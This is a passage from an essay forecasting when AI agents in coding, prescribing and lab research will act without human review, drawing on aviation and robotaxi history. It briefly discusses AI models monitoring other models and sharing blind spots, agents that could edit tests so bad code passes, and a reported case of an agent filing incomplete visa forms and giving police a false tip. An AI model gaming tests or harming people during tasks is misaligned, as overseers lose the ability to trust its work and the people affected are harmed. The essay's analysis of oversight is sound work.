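A random sample of this size would therefore support only an estimate of "probably between 1 and 24 years". This sample isn't random, because well-documented steps are easier to study than proposals that companies quietly dropped. The dates also depend on choices such as which aircraft to count, since the move to two-person crews took no time on small jets.

The sample is more useful for refuting general claims. EHang's certificates show that design approval is not always the last obstacle, and Waymo's ridership shows that a service can grow while most people distrust it. Each completed step also left a fallback in place, such as a second engine or a roadside to stop at, except Autoland, which was itself the fallback.

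### The argument for slow deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to spread over decades. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work.

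Progress is still slower when errors can cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself for a few hours, and its lost games harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much the driving could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this problem for agents that book travel or answer customers. They add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so agents may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

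Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the essay assumes many other fields will resemble self-driving. Its example from self-driving is a group of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night, a fault that is hard to find without real cars in a real lot. Programming may not fit this assumption, since an agent can run a test suite and find out within minutes that its code is wrong. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but rejects the essay's view of AI as a tool that people can keep under control.

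Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that making a product available is not the same as getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI, but conceded that their own view was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

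That judgement looks weaker now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. By November 2026 the two had changed their view somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a widening gap between agents' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

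The bottleneck argument has some support even in programming. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

### The argument from internal use

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

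Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If the causes multiply, AI's own contribution is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier pace.

In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. The group extrapolates from the new estimate and related data in several ways and gets dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own data, so an error in either source would affect more than one method. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

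The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The November report therefore surprised forecasters who had previously tended to overestimate the pace of progress.

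Their forecast doesn't depend on hospitals, banks or airlines adopting agents. A developer can use an agent in its own research without outside approval and before selling it to anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

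The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day and that, in OpenAI's view, humans are still central to AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, so faster research matters less than it seems. But a laboratory that gives agents access to its code, computers and credentials has already deployed them. Society can still be exposed to an accident inside the laboratory even if it adapts slowly to the resulting products.

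### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use

Part of the disagreement comes from forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Combining the two medians gives a rough chance of

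0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050.

The panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic, and it was already underestimating progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Aigazine, a technology website, reports that the same panel expects AI to handle 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%.

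| Source | Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% before 2028 | Capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 80% success at eight-hour software tasks, by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | Capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | Capability, price and availability |
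| Aigazine | 18% of US work hours by 2030 | Use |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects over decades | Use |

Even if there is a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, most workplaces could still change slowly for years afterwards. People who are good at forecasting what AI can do may be poor at forecasting how it will be used. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicted in a 2021 essay what AI would be like in 2026. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, his technical predictions proved remarkably accurate but his social ones did not, as he has acknowledged.

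None of the six forecasts covers when organisations will let an agent act without a person checking. The aviation and road cases are more direct evidence on that question, provided agents resemble aircraft in the ways that mattered.

### Where the analogy holds

**Can errors be undone?** Most coding errors do much less harm than flying errors because programmers can restore an earlier version of a program, while a plane crash can't be reversed. Errors by agents that act on the outside world fall in between. AI Forecast Ledger also summarises a report by The Verge that Anthropic's Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website and given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Someone can withdraw a form or correct a tip, but only after noticing the error, and by then the police may have acted.

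**How fast does evidence accumulate?** An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could complete 300,000 in a month. By the 3/T rule, an error-free month would show that it probably errs less than once in 100,000 tasks. No aircraft can build a record that quickly. This speed helps only if someone can recognise an error soon after it happens, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when a research result is subtly wrong.

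**Does the evidence survive an update?** An airliner type stays in service for decades, while developers replace models every few months. If the agent above got a new model every 90 days, each model would complete at most 900,000 tasks. Even a perfect record could then never show an error rate below about

3 ÷ 900,000 = 1 in 300,000.

Companies can partly make up for this by running a new model on thousands of recorded tasks before switching to it, although those tasks will miss situations that have not come up yet. An airline can't replay last year's flights with a new aircraft.

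**Do copies fail together?** They can, as the two engines of an airliner can when mechanics make the same mistake on both. The problem is worse if a company uses one copy of a model to check another. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change once in 10,000 tasks and an independent checker misses one in 100 of them. One harmful change per million tasks gets through. If a tenth of the harmful changes come from a blind spot that both share, the rate becomes

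(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 in 92,000,

or about 11 times as high.

**How large is the saving?** UBS estimated that pilotless flight would cut fares by around 10%. Offices can save more because wages make up more of their costs. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs and agents can do half the work for a tenth of the price, the firm saves 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of its costs. The firm can also phase out human checks on the agents' work, one kind of task at a time, and save money at each step, whereas an airline saves little until it removes a whole pilot from the aircraft.

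Airline flying is so safe that a replacement for the crew would need an enormous number of safe flights to show it was as good. Office work is much less reliable, so an agent would need a shorter record. If programmers introduced a serious fault in one change out of 200, an agent could show it was at least as reliable by making 600 changes in a row without one.

Regulators can ground an airliner that has no pilots, and a medical regulator can do much the same to an AI agent that prescribes drugs. Normally, no regulator has this power over coding agents or agents used inside an AI laboratory. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Without such rules, competition and the laboratory's own caution largely determine the pace.

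Without a regulator, companies can move faster, but they have one less reason to collect evidence like the airlines' records of engine shutdowns. A company that can drop human review whenever it likes may never measure which errors its reviewers were catching.

### An agent that writes code under test

A coding agent most resembles a robotaxi. It can stop when it is stuck, its small failures happen often enough for people to count them, and its users can start without much prior approval. Coding agents should move faster than Waymo, which took five years to go from demonstration to public service, because a company can undo most bad changes and doesn't put strangers at risk while the company is learning. Finished software is already waiting for human review, so companies have a strong reason to reduce that review.

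By the end of 2028, many large software companies will probably let agents release routine code changes without a person reading each one. This should happen first where tests are thorough and a faulty change is easy to reverse. People would still approve changes to payments, security and stored data, and check samples of the rest. The tests need protection because an agent that can edit them can make bad code pass.

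The prediction would be wrong if most such companies still had a person read every routine change at the end of 2028. It would also be wrong if companies stopped these reviews and then widely resumed them after serious failures, which would suggest that tests and reversals protect software less well than they appear to.

### An agent that prescribes medicine

Automatic landing is the closest case here, because regulators approved it only within a narrow operating domain, as Utah has done with prescription renewals.

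Evidence will come more slowly for prescription renewals than for code, because an unsuitable drug may take months to cause harm and a doctor may blame the illness instead. Showing that renewals cause serious harm less than once in 100,000 times would take 300,000 renewals with careful follow-up and no serious harm. At 1,000 renewals a day, that would take 300 days, plus the months of follow-up. The company would also have to keep the same model throughout or show that a new one behaves the same way.

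Agents that renew prescriptions could therefore spread to several more American states by about 2030. Agents probably won't start patients on new drugs without a doctor's decision until the mid-2030s or later, except for a few simple conditions. Doctors would handle the doubtful cases and audit samples of the rest. A model that outperforms every doctor in 2027 would shorten this timeline somewhat, but side effects would still take just as long to appear.

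This prediction is too slow if, before 2030, regulators in several states let agents start patients on a wide range of drugs without a doctor. It is too fast if few states have followed Utah by then despite good results from the trial. In that case, the obstacle is more likely to be professional opposition or liability than a lack of evidence. The history of the flight engineer makes such a delay plausible.

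### An agent that runs AI research inside a laboratory

None of the cases in the table is a good guide to when AI agents will get more freedom, because people outside the company caused most of the delays, and an AI lab can give its agents more freedom without asking anyone. The 737 MAX is the closest case for oversight, because there too the developer's own staff did most of the checking, but no outside body can refuse to approve an AI agent as the FAA could refuse to approve the plane.

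AI agents will therefore probably gain autonomy within months of becoming capable enough for it. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the success rate would reach about 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. A trend based on two figures is fragile, and researchers may change which tasks they hand over as agents improve. The projection is also weak evidence about research that takes weeks and has no clear right answer.

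By the end of 2028, agents at the leading laboratories will probably plan and run most routine experiments without a person approving each step. Other AI models would do most of the monitoring, and a few people would investigate what they flag. The agents and the models monitoring them might miss the same errors, and an undetected error could affect how a laboratory trains its next model.

If agents keep failing at open-ended work, that would count against the prediction. If expert reviewers still reject agents' papers in 2028, as they did in the study by Kapoor and colleagues, judgement is a harder obstacle than the AI Futures Project expects. Laboratories might also keep approving each experiment even after agents can run them reliably, which would show that internal caution can partly substitute for regulation. If a government gained the power to block internal use of agents before it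 began, the delays in the table would become relevant to laboratories too.
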